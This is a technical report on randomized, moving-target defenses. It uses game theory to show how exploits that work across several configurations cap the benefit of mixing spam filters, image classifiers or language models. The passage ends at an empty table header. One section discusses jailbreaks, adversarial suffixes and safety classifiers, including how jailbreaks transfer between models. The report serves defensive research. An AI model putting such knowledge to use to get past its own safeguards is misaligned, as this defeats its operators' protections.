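# How shared vulnerabilities limit the benefit of randomizing defenses

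## Randomized defenses and exploits that break more than one configuration

In a randomized defense, the defender keeps several working versions of a system ready and picks one at random to handle each request. The practice comes from computer security, where the versions may differ in operating system, network address or program code. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning, where the versions may be spam filters, image classifiers or language models. An attacker who has prepared for one version may face another, and the attack then fails unless it also works on that version.

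A *configuration* is one complete version of the defended system that could handle a request. An *exploit* is an input, or a fixed way of altering inputs, that makes at least one configuration fail. Suppose a defender has two configurations, A and B, and an attacker has two exploits. Exploit 1 always defeats A and never B, and exploit 2 always defeats B and never A. If the defender runs only one configuration, the attacker can send the exploit that defeats it and succeed every time. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin for each request to choose the configuration, each exploit works half the time, so the attacker's success rate falls from 100 to 50 percent. Neither configuration is harder to break than before, so the whole gain comes from forcing the attacker to guess which one will handle the request.

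Now give the attacker exploit 3, which defeats both A and B. The coin toss no longer matters.

| | Exploit 1 | Exploit 2 | Exploit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Configuration B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fair coin between A and B | 50% | 50% | 100% |

*Mixing* means choosing the configuration for each request at random, with fixed probabilities. Adding configurations does not by itself reduce the attacker's chance of success. With ten equally likely configurations that each require a different exploit, the attacker would succeed 10 percent of the time. If one exploit defeats all ten, the attacker can use it and succeed every time.

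### Moving-target defense

In computer security the idea is called *moving-target defense*, though it is older than the name. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, trace it to work on fault tolerance in the 1970s, such as n-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that one team's mistake does not bring down every copy. They also mention later work on software and network diversity modeled on biology.

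The term "moving-target defense" became common in 2009. NITRD, the US government's research program for networking and information technology, had asked engineers and scientists for ways to fundamentally change cybersecurity. It sorted about 238 responses into five themes and summed up moving-target defense as "attacks only work once if at all". NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs’ Report* (2009) explains the reasoning. Names, addresses and software stay the same for long periods, so an attacker can take time to study a system, plan an attack, and then use it on one system after another. If the system keeps changing, what the attacker has learned goes out of date before it can be used.

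The co-chairs split the defense into a "space to move" and a mechanism for moving through it. They warned, when the defense was first named, that identical spare copies do not make a space to move, because a vulnerability in one copy is probably present in all of them. The copies have to differ in ways that stop an attack on one from working on another.

Moving target defenses also need randomness, because an attacker with time to watch will learn to predict a fixed schedule and plan around it, as Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*.

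*Moving Target Defense for Robust Monitoring of Electric Grid Transformers* (2020) describes such a defense by a set *C* of configurations, a timing function *T* that determines when the defender moves, and a movement strategy *M* that determines where. Mixing is the special case in which the defender moves at every request and uses the same probabilities each time. The paper notes that moving among the configurations in *C* cannot improve robustness when a single attack can cripple all of them. It therefore looks for a set in which each attack allowed by its threat model can cripple only one configuration.

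Mixing differs in one respect from the 2009 account, in which the defender benefits because the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Under mixing, the attacker may know every configuration in full and keep that knowledge indefinitely, but doesn't know which one the defender will draw next.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Randomized classifiers predate the 2009 summit. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) argued that a spam filter becomes harder to evade if the spammer cannot tell exactly where it separates spam from legitimate email. In the paper's example, one of two filters, chosen with equal probability, judges the message. The spammer gains 5 units if the message gets through and nothing if it does not. A light rewrite subtracts 3 units from the spammer's payoff and gets the message past filter 1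 only. A heavy rewrite subtracts 6 and gets it past both.

Against filter 1 alone, the spammer earns 5 − 3 = 2 from the light rewrite, so the spammer makes it. When the filter is chosen at random, the spammer earns an average of 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 from the light rewrite and 5 − 6 = −1 from the heavy one. The spammer's best choice is then to leave the message alone, and both filters catch it.

The heavy rewrite is a shared exploit, and randomization stops the spammer here only because that exploit costs more than the message is worth. If it cost 4, the spammer would use it for a sure profit of 1, which is less than the 2 available against filter 1 alone but still makes the attack worthwhile. If it were free, choosing the filter at random would achieve nothing.

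Colbaugh and Glass (2013), in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries*, brought the security term to machine learning. A year later Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, interpreted moving-target defense as a policy that switches among several trained classifiers from one input to the next. They asked how well an attacker could reconstruct the defender's behavior by watching its decisions. For two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs, with the defender using one of them with probability *p*, even an attacker with unlimited observations errs at a rate of

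$$\Delta \cdot \min(p,\, 1-p).$$

If two classifiers disagree on 10 percent of inputs and the defender chooses between them with a fair coin, the attacker's reconstruction is wrong 5 percent of the time, and it is never wrong if they always agree. In their spam experiments, Vorobeychik and Li trained two classifiers on separate halves of the features and switched between them at random. Switching misled the attacker when the defender had little training data. The advantage faded with more data, which they attribute to the classifiers becoming more alike as both became more accurate. This is a problem for defenders, who want configurations that are both accurate and different. However, the result concerns the attacker's error in copying the system, which is not a direct measure of how often attacks get through.

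### Success rates, overlap and transfer

In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) present a system that classifies each image with a neural network drawn at random. To choose the probability of drawing each network, they measured the *success rate* of every exploit on every network. The success rate is the percentage of requests on which a given exploit defeats a given configuration, here a network.

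One of their experiments used three networks with quite different designs to read handwritten digits: a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron and a hierarchical recurrent network. For each network, the researchers prepared one exploit, a method of altering images slightly so that the network misreads them. They then tried each exploit on all three networks with the 10,000 images of the test set.

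| Configuration | Exploit built on the convolutional network | Exploit built on the perceptron | Exploit built on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Recurrent network | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |

Each row is a configuration and each column an exploit. The defender chooses how often to use each row; the attacker chooses a column. If the defender uses configuration *n* with probability *pₙ*, and exploit *u* has success rate *e* on it, then the attacker who sends *u* succeeds at the weighted average of the column:

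$$\sum_n p_n \, e_{n,u}.$$

If the defender picks each network with probability one third, the three exploits succeed on average 72.1, 75.5 and 59.2 percent of the time. An attacker who knows these probabilities picks the exploit built on the perceptron and succeeds 75.5 percent of the time. If the defender ran only the convolutional network, the hardest of the three to defeat, the attacker would succeed 88.4 percent of the time. Mixing therefore helps, but far less than it would have if each exploit had worked only on the network it came from. In that case, the attacker's best success rate against the equal mixture would have been a third of 98.0 percent, or 32.7 percent.

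The difference comes from *overlap*, the extent to which one exploit defeats several configurations. Sengupta and colleagues proposed a score called differential immunity that measures the lack of overlap. Overlap describes a whole column of the table, regardless of where the exploit was developed. *Transfer* is narrower and occurs when an exploit developed on one configuration succeeds against another. The table's diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each exploit against the network it was developed on. The other six cells show transfer, and five of them exceed 50 percent.

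Transfer between two networks can also be stronger in one direction than the other. The exploit built on the convolutional network defeats the recurrent network on 64.3 percent of images, while the one built on the recurrent network defeats the convolutional network on only 25.4 percent. A single measure of the networks' similarity would not show this difference. An exploit can also have high overlap without any transfer in this sense, if the attacker developed it against all the configurations at once.

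Each entry is an average over many images, so it does not show which images a network fails on. Two networks that each fail on half of the altered images may fail on the same half or on opposite halves. An attacker who commits to one exploit before seeing the image does equally well in both cases. An attacker who can pick a different exploit for each image may not, so the averages may not be enough to predict that attacker's success.

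### Jailbreaks, adversarial suffixes and safety classifiers

For language models, the failure is usually a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets the model to give help it was trained or instructed to refuse. The same table applies. The exploit is a fixed way of rewording or wrapping a harmful request, and its success rate is the share of such requests on which the configuration then provides the forbidden help. Success is harder to measure than with digits because a person or another model has to judge whether an answer counts as help. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, counted 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defenses in the literature up to August 2026. They found that a model that reliably refuses plainly harmful requests does not necessarily withstand jailbreaks, and that how well a defense works depends heavily on the model and the attack.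 Each attack therefore has to be tested against each configuration to measure its success rate.

An *adversarial suffix* is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to jailbreak a model. It fits the definition of an exploit well because the attacker can reuse it across many requests. *SmoothLLM*, a defense from 2023, relied on the finding that machine-generated attack prompts like these tend to stop working after small changes to their characters. It randomly altered several copies of each prompt and combined the model's responses, so it is also a randomized defense, but it randomizes the input rather than the configuration.

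A *safety classifier* is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak defenses, puts hand-written filtering rules in the same group as classifiers that check a prompt before it reaches the main model. It also covers defenses that write explicit safety rules into the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions to the model. A defender can vary any of these parts. If the deployed system consists of a model, a system prompt and a classifier, the configuration is all three together, and an exploit has to get through the combination.

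Researchers applied moving-target defense to language models soon after chatbots came into wide use. *Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) proposed a version that draws on several models and is meant to avoid both harmful answers and needless refusals. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) focused on companies that use a model through a paid API and so cannot inspect or retrain it. These companies can still vary what surrounds the model, which is one reason randomization appeals to them.

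### The basic model

The simplest analysis of mixing rests on three assumptions about the attacker, and each of them matters to the result.

The attacker knows how likely each configuration is but not which one will be drawn. Biggio and colleagues already made this assumption in 2008, when they tested a spam filter that picked one of 100 sets of weights. Their spammer knew all 100 sets and knew that they were equally likely. Sengupta and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that an attacker can infer the probabilities by probing the system or observing its traffic for long enough. The assumption is pessimistic, but a defense that survives it does not depend on keeping its design secret. The draw must still stay hidden until the attacker has committed to an exploit. If a model's style of writing revealed which configuration was about to answer, the coin toss in the opening example would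 be useless.

The attacker also has only one attempt. This favors the defender, because an attacker who can retry or adapt the exploit to the defense will do better.

Finally, the attacker chooses from a fixed list of exploits, the columns of the table, and each takes the same effort. The fixed list is probably the most fragile assumption. Sengupta and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the set of known attacks. Without exploit 3 in the opening table, the coin toss appears to halve the attacker's success, when in fact it has no effect. For any mixture, adding an exploit can raise the attacker's best success rate or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, because the attacker can still use all the others. Even if its entries are perfectly accurate, a table of tested exploits therefore gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

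## How shared exploits limit the gain from mixing

If the attacker has one attempt and a fixed list of exploits, the table of success rates is enough to calculate how much a defender can gain by mixing. The calculation comes from game theory, but most of it needs only weighted averages. Derivations below without a cited source are original to this report.

### The game value

The formulas below keep the symbols $e_{n,u}$ for success rates and $p_n$ for the defender's probabilities, with success rates written as fractions between 0 and 1. Since the attacker sends the exploit with the highest weighted average, the defender wants to make that average as low as possible. The *game value* V is the attacker's success rate when the defender has done this:

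$$V = \min_{p}\, \max_{u} \sum_n p_n\, e_{n,u}.$$

Take two configurations and two exploits:

| | Exploit 1 | Exploit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 70% | 30% |
| Configuration B | 30% | 90% |

If the defender runs only A, the attacker uses exploit 1 and succeeds 70 percent of the time. Running only B is worse, because exploit 2 then works 90 percent of the time. If a fair coin chooses between A and B, exploit 1 succeeds 50 percent of the time and exploit 2 succeeds 60 percent, so the attacker uses exploit 2. The defender does better by using A more often, since A resists exploit 2 better. If A handles 60 percent of requests, exploit 1 succeeds at 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 percent and exploit 2 at 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 90 = 54 percent. Using A more would raise exploit 1's success rate, and using it less would raise exploit 2's, so V is 54 percent. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres,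 2015) describes this method of equalizing payoffs for small games. For larger tables, linear programming finds the best probabilities.

Now suppose the attacker commits first, sending exploit 1 with probability 60 percent and exploit 2 otherwise, and the defender knows these probabilities. The attacker succeeds against A with probability 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 percent, and against B with probability 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 90 = 54 percent. The attacker therefore succeeds 54 percent of the time whatever the defender does, the same rate as before.

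The two numbers agree for every finite table. This is the *minimax theorem*, which in the present notation reads

$$\min_{p}\, \max_{u} \sum_n p_n\, e_{n,u} \;=\; \max_{q}\, \min_{n} \sum_u q_u\, e_{n,u},$$

where $q_u$ is the probability that the attacker sends exploit *u*. Karlin and Peres give a proof. John von Neumann first proved the theorem in 1928; Émile Borel had suspected that some games might have no such common value, according to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved a version for classifiers in which the attacker has no finite list and may move each input anywhere within a set distance. In their version the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the common value.

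The theorem gives a way to check a claim that the game value V equals some rate r. V is at most r if some mixture of configurations holds every exploit to a success rate of r or less, and at least r if some mixture of exploits achieves a success rate of r or more against every configuration. If both conditions hold, V equals r.

### The floor and the largest possible gain

Two numbers that anyone can read off the table without solving the game confine V to a range. One is the *floor*, the highest success rate that some single exploit achieves against every configuration:

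$$F = \max_{u}\, \min_{n}\, e_{n,u}.$$

To find it, take the lowest entry in each exploit's column, and then the highest of these. The other number is the worst case of the best single configuration:

$$S = \min_{n}\, \max_{u}\, e_{n,u}.$$

This is the attacker's success rate if the defender runs only the configuration whose most damaging exploit does the least damage.

V cannot be below F. Some exploit succeeds at a rate of at least F on every configuration, and a weighted average of numbers that are all at least F is itself at least F, whatever the weights. V also cannot be above S, because the defender may put all the probability on the best single configuration. Therefore

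$$F \le V \le S,$$

and the gain from mixing, S − V, cannot exceed S − F. In the example, F is 30 percent and S is 70 percent, which caps the gain at 40 percentage points. The actual gain is 16.

If F equals S, mixing gains nothing, as in the opening example with exploit 3, where both are 100 percent. For the three digit-reading networks that Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati tested, F is 63.6 percent and S is 88.4 percent, so mixing could gain at most 24.8 percentage points.

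A small example by Meunier and colleagues shows where a floor can come from. Two classifiers sort points on a line into two classes. Half of the points belong to one class and sit at 0. The other half belong to the other class and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move each point by at most one unit. Both classifiers misclassify the outer points if the attacker moves them to 0. But the attacker has to move the points at 0 left to fool the first classifier and right to fool the second.

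The right attack works on every point against either classifier alone. If a fair coin picks the classifier, the attack still works on all of the outer points but, on average, on only half of the points at 0, so it succeeds 75 percent of the time overall. Each attack succeeds 100 percent of the time on the classifier it targets and 50 percent of the time on the other. This 50 percent floor comes entirely from the outer points, where one move fools both classifiers, so the coin toss helps only with the points at 0.

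The limit S − F can also be far above the actual gain. Suppose configuration A fails half the time against each of two exploits, configuration B always fails against exploit 1 and never against exploit 2, and configuration C does the reverse. Running A alone gives S = 50 percent. The floor F is 0, because exploit 1 never works on C and exploit 2 never works on B, so the limit is 50 points. But an attacker who chooses between the two exploits by coin toss succeeds half the time against each configuration, so V is 50 percent and the defender gains nothing by mixing. A low floor is necessary but not sufficient for a large gain.

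The upper bound V ≤ S also holds only if the defender chooses the probabilities well. Equal probabilities can be worse than no mixing, as Sengupta and colleagues found for a set of networks.

### How much more configurations can help

With *m* configurations, mixing can divide the attacker's success rate by at most *m*. However the defender sets the probabilities, at least one configuration must have a probability of 1/*m* or more, because *m* numbers that are all smaller than 1/*m* cannot add up to 1. The attacker can aim at that configuration with the exploit that works best on it. By the definition of S, this exploit succeeds on it at a rate of at least S. Even if the exploit fails on every other configuration, the attacker succeeds at a rate of at least S/*m*. Together with the floor, this gives

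$$V \ge \max\!\left(F,\ \frac{S}{m}\right).$$

The second term shrinks as the defender adds configurations, but the first shrinks only if a new configuration resists the shared exploits better than the existing ones do.

Suppose each of the *m* configurations has its own exploit, which always works on it and never on any other. The attacker also has one shared exploit that works 20 percent of the time on every configuration. If the defender chooses each configuration with equal probability, each single-target exploit succeeds at a rate of 1/*m*, and no other choice of probabilities would lower all of these rates. The shared exploit succeeds 20 percent of the time under any mixture. The game value is therefore the larger of 1/*m* and 20 percent.

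| Number of configurations | Best single-target exploit | Shared exploit | Game value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 20% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 20% | 20% |

The defender gains nothing from adding configurations beyond five, even though the shared exploit fails four times out of five. A defender who considered only the single-target exploits would expect a hundred configurations to limit the attacker's success rate to 1 percent, but the actual rate would be 20 percent.

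More generally, S/*m* falls below F once *m* exceeds S/F. If a shared exploit works half as often as the best targeted one, a third configuration of the same kind adds no benefit. A configuration that is immune to the shared exploit can still help. Suppose the defender in the example has five configurations and adds a sixth that has its own perfect exploit but is immune to the shared one. With equal probabilities, the shared exploit now succeeds 5/6 × 20 = 16.7 percent of the time, as does each single-target exploit (1/6). V falls from 20 to 16.7 percent, whereas adding ninety-five configurations on which the shared exploit works 20 percent of the time would not have lowered it.

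Adding a configuration does not help the defender if every exploit works at least as often on it as on an existing one, because the defender could shift any probability given to the new configuration to the existing one without helping any exploit. A copy of an existing configuration is the simplest example. Karlin and Peres call this relation *domination*, and it also applies when the new configuration is no better against any exploit than some mixture of the old ones.

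How vulnerable the new configuration is on its own matters too, even when there is no overlap. Let $s_n$ be the success rate of the best exploit against configuration *n*. An attacker who aims at *n* succeeds at a rate of at least $p_n s_n$. If the defender holds the attacker to V, each $p_n$ can be at most $V/s_n$, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

$$V \ge \frac{1}{\sum_n 1/s_n}.$$

The two sides are equal when every exploit works on only one configuration and the defender uses each configuration in proportion to $1/s_n$. If the best exploit against a single configuration succeeds 20 percent of the time, adding a second that is equally hard to defeat can lower V to 10 percent. If the second instead always falls to its own exploit, adding it can lower V only to 1/(5 + 1), or 16.7 percent, because the defender must use that configuration only rarely.

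Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved related bounds for image classifiers that the defender draws at random. Their attacker is stronger because it sees each image before choosing how to alter it. A classifier's adversarial risk is the share of images it misclassifies under the best attack on it. If the risks in increasing order are $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_M$, the risk of any mixture is at least the smallest of $\eta_1,\ \eta_2/2,\ \dots,\ \eta_M/M$, and at most $\eta_M$. Here too, mixing M classifiers cannot cut the risk by more than a factor of M.

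For two classifiers with risks of 20 and 100 percent, the lower bound on the mixture's risk is the smaller of 20 and 50 percent. Mixing them is therefore no better than using the first classifier alone, whereas in the game with fixed exploits it could lower the risk to 16.7 percent. An attacker who can choose which classifier to target for each image does better because they can attack the first on the images where it is vulnerable and the second on all the others.

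### Covering all configurations with exploits

When each exploit either always or never works on a given configuration, V has an exact formula, and each exploit can be described by the set of configurations it breaks. A group of exploits is a *cover* if every configuration is vulnerable to at least one of them. If the attacker has a cover of *k* exploits and sends one of them at random, it works with probability at least 1/*k*, so V is at least 1/*k*.

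This holds however many configurations there are. If three exploits together break a thousand configurations, the attacker succeeds at least a third of the time. The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's probabilities, so keeping them secret would not help.

A bound based on the size of the smallest cover can still understate the attacker's chance of success. For example, with three configurations, exploit 1 might break configurations 1 and 2, exploit 2 might break 1 and 3, and exploit 3 might break 2 and 3. Any two exploits form a cover, so an attacker who picks between two of them with equal probability succeeds with probability at least one half. An attacker who picks among all three with equal probability succeeds with probability two thirds, because two of the three exploits break each configuration.

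To get the exact value, allow fractions of exploits. Give each exploit *u* a weight $w_u$ of zero or more, so that for every configuration the weights of the exploits that break it add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is the *fractional covering number* κ. In the example with three configurations, a weight of one half on each exploit is enough, which gives κ = 1.5. The result is

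$$V = \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

The proof has one part for the attacker and one for the defender. The attacker assigns each exploit *u* a weight $w_u$ so that the weights sum to κ and cover every configuration, meaning that the exploits that break any given configuration have a total weight of at least 1. The attacker then sends exploit *u* with probability $w_u/\kappa$, and so succeeds with probability at least 1/κ whichever configuration handles the request.

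The defender can give each configuration *n* a weight $y_n \ge 0$, so that the configurations broken by any one exploit have a total weight of at most 1. Let π be the largest possible total weight of all configurations. If the defender chooses weights that reach this total and uses configuration *n* with probability $y_n/\pi$, each exploit succeeds with probability at most 1/π. The game value therefore lies between 1/κ and 1/π.

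Minimizing the exploits' total weight and maximizing the configurations' total weight are linear programs. They are *duals*, meaning that the variables of one correspond to the constraints of the other. By the duality theorem of linear programming, their optimal totals are equal, so κ = π, and V = 1/κ.

Pelekis (2014) proves this result in *Search Games on Hypergraphs* for a game in which one player picks a point and the other picks one of several sets, winning if the set contains the point. Here each point is a configuration, and each set contains the configurations that one exploit breaks. The proof assumes that every configuration falls to at least one exploit. Otherwise the defender can run a configuration that no exploit on the list breaks, and V is 0. *Linear Programming Complementation* (2019) refers readers to a book by Scheinerman and Ullman for a survey of fractional graph theory,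 which studies such quantities.

V is easy to calculate from the formula when the exploits are symmetric. Suppose ten configurations are arranged in a circle and each of ten exploits breaks *k* neighboring ones, starting from a different configuration. If the defender chooses among the configurations with equal probability, every exploit succeeds with probability *k*/10. Each configuration is also broken with probability *k*/10 if the attacker chooses among the exploits with equal probability. Because these probabilities match, V is *k*/10 and κ is 10/*k*.

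| Configurations that each exploit breaks | Fractional covering number | Floor | Game value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10 | 0% | 10% |
| 5 of 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.11 | 0% | 90% |

The defender has ten configurations in every row, and no exploit breaks all of them, so the floor is 0 throughout. Yet the gain over a single configuration, which some exploit always breaks, shrinks from 90 points to 10. The floor rises above 0 only if an exploit has some success against every configuration. An exploit that breaks nine of the ten therefore leaves the floor at 0, though it does nearly as much damage as one that breaks all ten.

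The values that V can take depend on how many exploits break each configuration. Chung, Füredi and colleagues (1988), in *On the Fractional Covering Number of Hypergraphs*, study the covering number with the roles of points and sets exchanged. For this game, their results mean that if exactly two exploits break each configuration, 2κ is always a whole number, so V can only be 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. If exactly three exploits break each configuration, κ can be any rational number that is at least 1, so V can be any rational number above 0 and up to 1. Even with only three exploits per configuration, then, a defender can infer almost nothing from the count alone about how much mixing helps.

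The formula also works when success rates fall between 0 and 100 percent, as they usually do. An exploit with weight $w_u$ then contributes $w_u e_{n,u}$ toward covering configuration *n*. For the first table in this section, the smallest total weight is 1.85, which gives 1/1.85, or 54 percent, as found earlier.

### Why comparing configurations in pairs is not enough

Counting the exploits that each pair of configurations shares is not enough to determine V, even when every exploit either always or never works against a given configuration.

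In the earlier example, three exploits break configurations {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Every pair of configurations has exactly one exploit in common, and V is 2/3. If a single exploit that breaks {1, 2, 3} replaces those three, every pair still has exactly one exploit in common, but V is 1 and mixing has no benefit.

V differs between the two cases even when the same number of exploits breaks each configuration. Two exploits break each configuration in the first case, and only one does in the second. Suppose the second case also has three more exploits, each of which breaks a different one of the three configurations and no other. Two exploits now break each configuration in both cases, and each pair still shares exactly one, but V remains 2/3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Telling the cases apart requires knowing the full set of configurations that each exploit breaks.

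The discrepancy grows with the number of configurations. With ten configurations and a separate exploit for each of the 45 pairs, the defender can limit every exploit to a 20 percent success rate by using all ten equally often. The attacker can guarantee the same rate by choosing uniformly at random among the 45 exploits, so V is 20 percent. If a single exploit breaks all ten configurations instead, V is 100 percent, even though each pair still shares exactly one exploit.

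Pairwise comparisons can bound V. If a defender finds *k* configurations and no exploit breaks any two of them, choosing only among those *k* with equal probability keeps V at or below 1/*k*. If every pair among *m* configurations shares an exploit, V is at least 2/*m*, because the two most probable configurations have a combined probability of at least 2/*m* and one exploit breaks both. Pairwise comparisons alone don't determine where V falls between 2/*m* and 1.

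Transfer rates between pairs of language models have the same defect. Suppose an attacker has ten jailbreaks that always work on model A, and that four of them also work on model B and four on model C. If the same four work on both B and C, each of those four defeats all three models and V is 100 percent. If the four that work on B are different from the four that work on C, the defender can choose between B and C at random with equal probability, and none of the ten jailbreaks will succeed more than 50 percent of the time. A pairwise table would show a transfer rate of 40 percent from A to B and from A to C in both cases. To compute V, researchers need separate results for each jailbreak.

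## Differential immunity: definition, results and faults

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati proposed *differential immunity* as a single number to measure how much a defender could gain from mixing a set of neural networks. It scores how unevenly each exploit affects the set. It is the best-known attempt to measure overlap for a randomized defense, and its faults matter because other summaries of a table of success rates can share them.

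### The formula

For each exploit *u*, let $h_u$ be its highest success rate on any configuration in the set and $l_u$ its lowest, both in percent. The differential immunity δ of the set against a list of exploits is

$$\delta = \min_{u}\ \frac{h_u - l_u + 1}{h_u + 1}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the two success rates, plus 1. A large gap means the defender has at least one configuration that resists the exploit much better than another. The denominator lowers the score for the same gap when the exploit is more powerful. An exploit that succeeds on 30 percent of requests at best and 10 percent at worst scores 21/31, or 0.68, while one that succeeds on 90 percent at best and 70 percent at worst scores 21/91, or 0.23.

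The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an exploit never works. Without the 1 in the numerator, every exploit that works equally well everywhere would score 0, whether it succeeded 5 percent of the time or always. Because the formula takes the minimum, the exploit with the lowest fraction sets the score for the whole set. In slides from 2019, Sengupta and colleagues describe δ as a measure of worst-case transferability.

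A little algebra turns the formula into

$$\delta = 1 - \max_{u}\ \frac{l_u}{h_u + 1}.$$

Apart from the added 1, the score is therefore one minus the ratio of an exploit's success on the configuration most resistant to it to its success on the least resistant one. The score is 1 if every exploit fails completely on at least one configuration. It is lowest, at 1/101 or about 0.01, if some exploit always works on all of them.

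### Three networks that read digits

The first experiment used the three digit-reading networks from the start of this report. The exploits came from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases a network's error. The table below gives each exploit's success rates on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The last two columns are for mixtures of the three networks.

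| Exploit built on | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Fraction in the formula | Against equal mixture | Against optimal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.4% | 63.6% | 0.29 | 72.1% | 70.9% |
| Perceptron | 98.0% | 52.5% | 0.47 | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Recurrent network | 90.4% | 25.4% | 0.72 | 59.2% | 70.9% |

The exploit built on the convolutional network has the lowest fraction, (88.4 − 63.6 + 1)/(88.4 + 1), so δ is 0.29. The same exploit sets the floor of 63.6 percent.

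In the optimal mixture that the researchers report, the convolutional network handles 27.4 percent of requests, the perceptron 6.1 percent and the recurrent network 66.5 percent. The recurrent network's own exploit succeeds against it 90.4 percent of the time but is much weaker against the other two networks. The defender can therefore use the recurrent network more often until its exploit becomes as successful against the mixture as the other two exploits.

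The attacker can guarantee the same 70.9 percent by sending the three exploits with probabilities of about 63, 22 and 15 percent, which confirms the defender's mixture is optimal. Sengupta and colleagues round the result to 70 percent. The best single network fails 88.4 percent of the time, so mixing gains 17.5 of the 24.8 percentage points between that rate and the floor. The researchers presented the method as an addition to other defenses, which seems right because the system still misreads about seven in ten altered digits.

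These figures assume that every input comes from an attacker. The full method also counts ordinary users. If a share α of inputs is adversarial and network *n* reads ordinary images with accuracy $a_n$, the defender chooses the probabilities that maximize

$$\min_{u} \sum_n p_n \left[\alpha\,(100 - e_{n,u}) + (1-\alpha)\,a_n\right].$$

At α = 0 the defender runs the most accurate network. At α = 1 the second term disappears and the problem becomes finding the game value. The defender has to guess α, but a wrong guess seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In the published experiments, accuracy stayed within about 3 percentage points of the best possible when the true α differed from the assumed one by up to 50 percent.

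### Six networks on ImageNet

The second experiment used six well-known networks that classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The exploits were *universal perturbations*. Each is a fixed pattern, computed for a particular network, that makes the network misclassify most images when added to them. This matches the basic model closely because the attacker commits to a single exploit for all images.

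| Configuration | VGG-F exploit | CaffeNet exploit | GoogLeNet exploit | VGG-16 exploit | VGG-19 exploit | ResNet-152 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| CaffeNet | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
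| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

VGG-19 is the best single network, with a worst-case attacker success rate of 77.8 percent. Choosing among all six networks with equal probability lowers that rate to 64.6 percent, and the optimal mixture lowers it to 58.1 percent. The optimal mixture uses VGG-19 for 40.1 percent of images, GoogLeNet for 24.1, ResNet-152 for 18.7 and CaffeNet for 17.1, and leaves out VGG-F and VGG-16. No mixture can lower the rate below 47.7 percent, because the exploit built on GoogLeNet succeeds at least that often against every network. Having six networks to choose from therefore lowers the attacker's success rate by 19.7 points compared with VGG-19 alone, not much more than the gain from three networks on digits.

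Exploits built on either of the two closely related networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, work on the other more than 73 percent of the time, so the defender gains little from having both. CaffeNet is one of the weakest networks in the set on its own, but the mixture includes it because exploits built on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 work relatively badly on it.

Mixing also somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. ResNet-152 alone classifies 95.5 percent of them correctly, while the optimal mixture would average about 91.7 percent, based on the accuracies the researchers list for each network.

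The printed score for this experiment does not match the table. The exploit built on GoogLeNet has the lowest fraction, (78.9 − 47.7 + 1)/(78.9 + 1), which gives a δ of 0.40, but the September 2017 version of the paper gives 0.34. Sengupta and colleagues revised the preprint again in August 2019, the year they published it, but the discrepancy remained. Sengupta's 2020 doctoral dissertation, *The What, When, and How of Strategic Movement in Adversarial Settings*, repeats the success rates, the formula and the value of 0.34.

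The dissertation also gives the mixture's accuracy under attack as 42.88 percent, whereas the table and the printed probabilities give 41.88. This looks like a one-digit slip. It raises the reported gain to 20.68 points, which also appears in the 2019 slides. The wrong δ matters more than this error, which is harmless in itself, because the researchers use these numbers to argue that δ predicts the gain.

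### Networks trained to resist attack

In 2017 the researchers also tested the three digit-reading networks after *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from altered images paired with their correct labels. They added a stronger exploit, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches repeatedly for an alteration that works.

| Configuration | Fast gradient, convolutional | Fast gradient, perceptron | Fast gradient, recurrent | Carlini-Wagner |
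|---|---|---|---|---|
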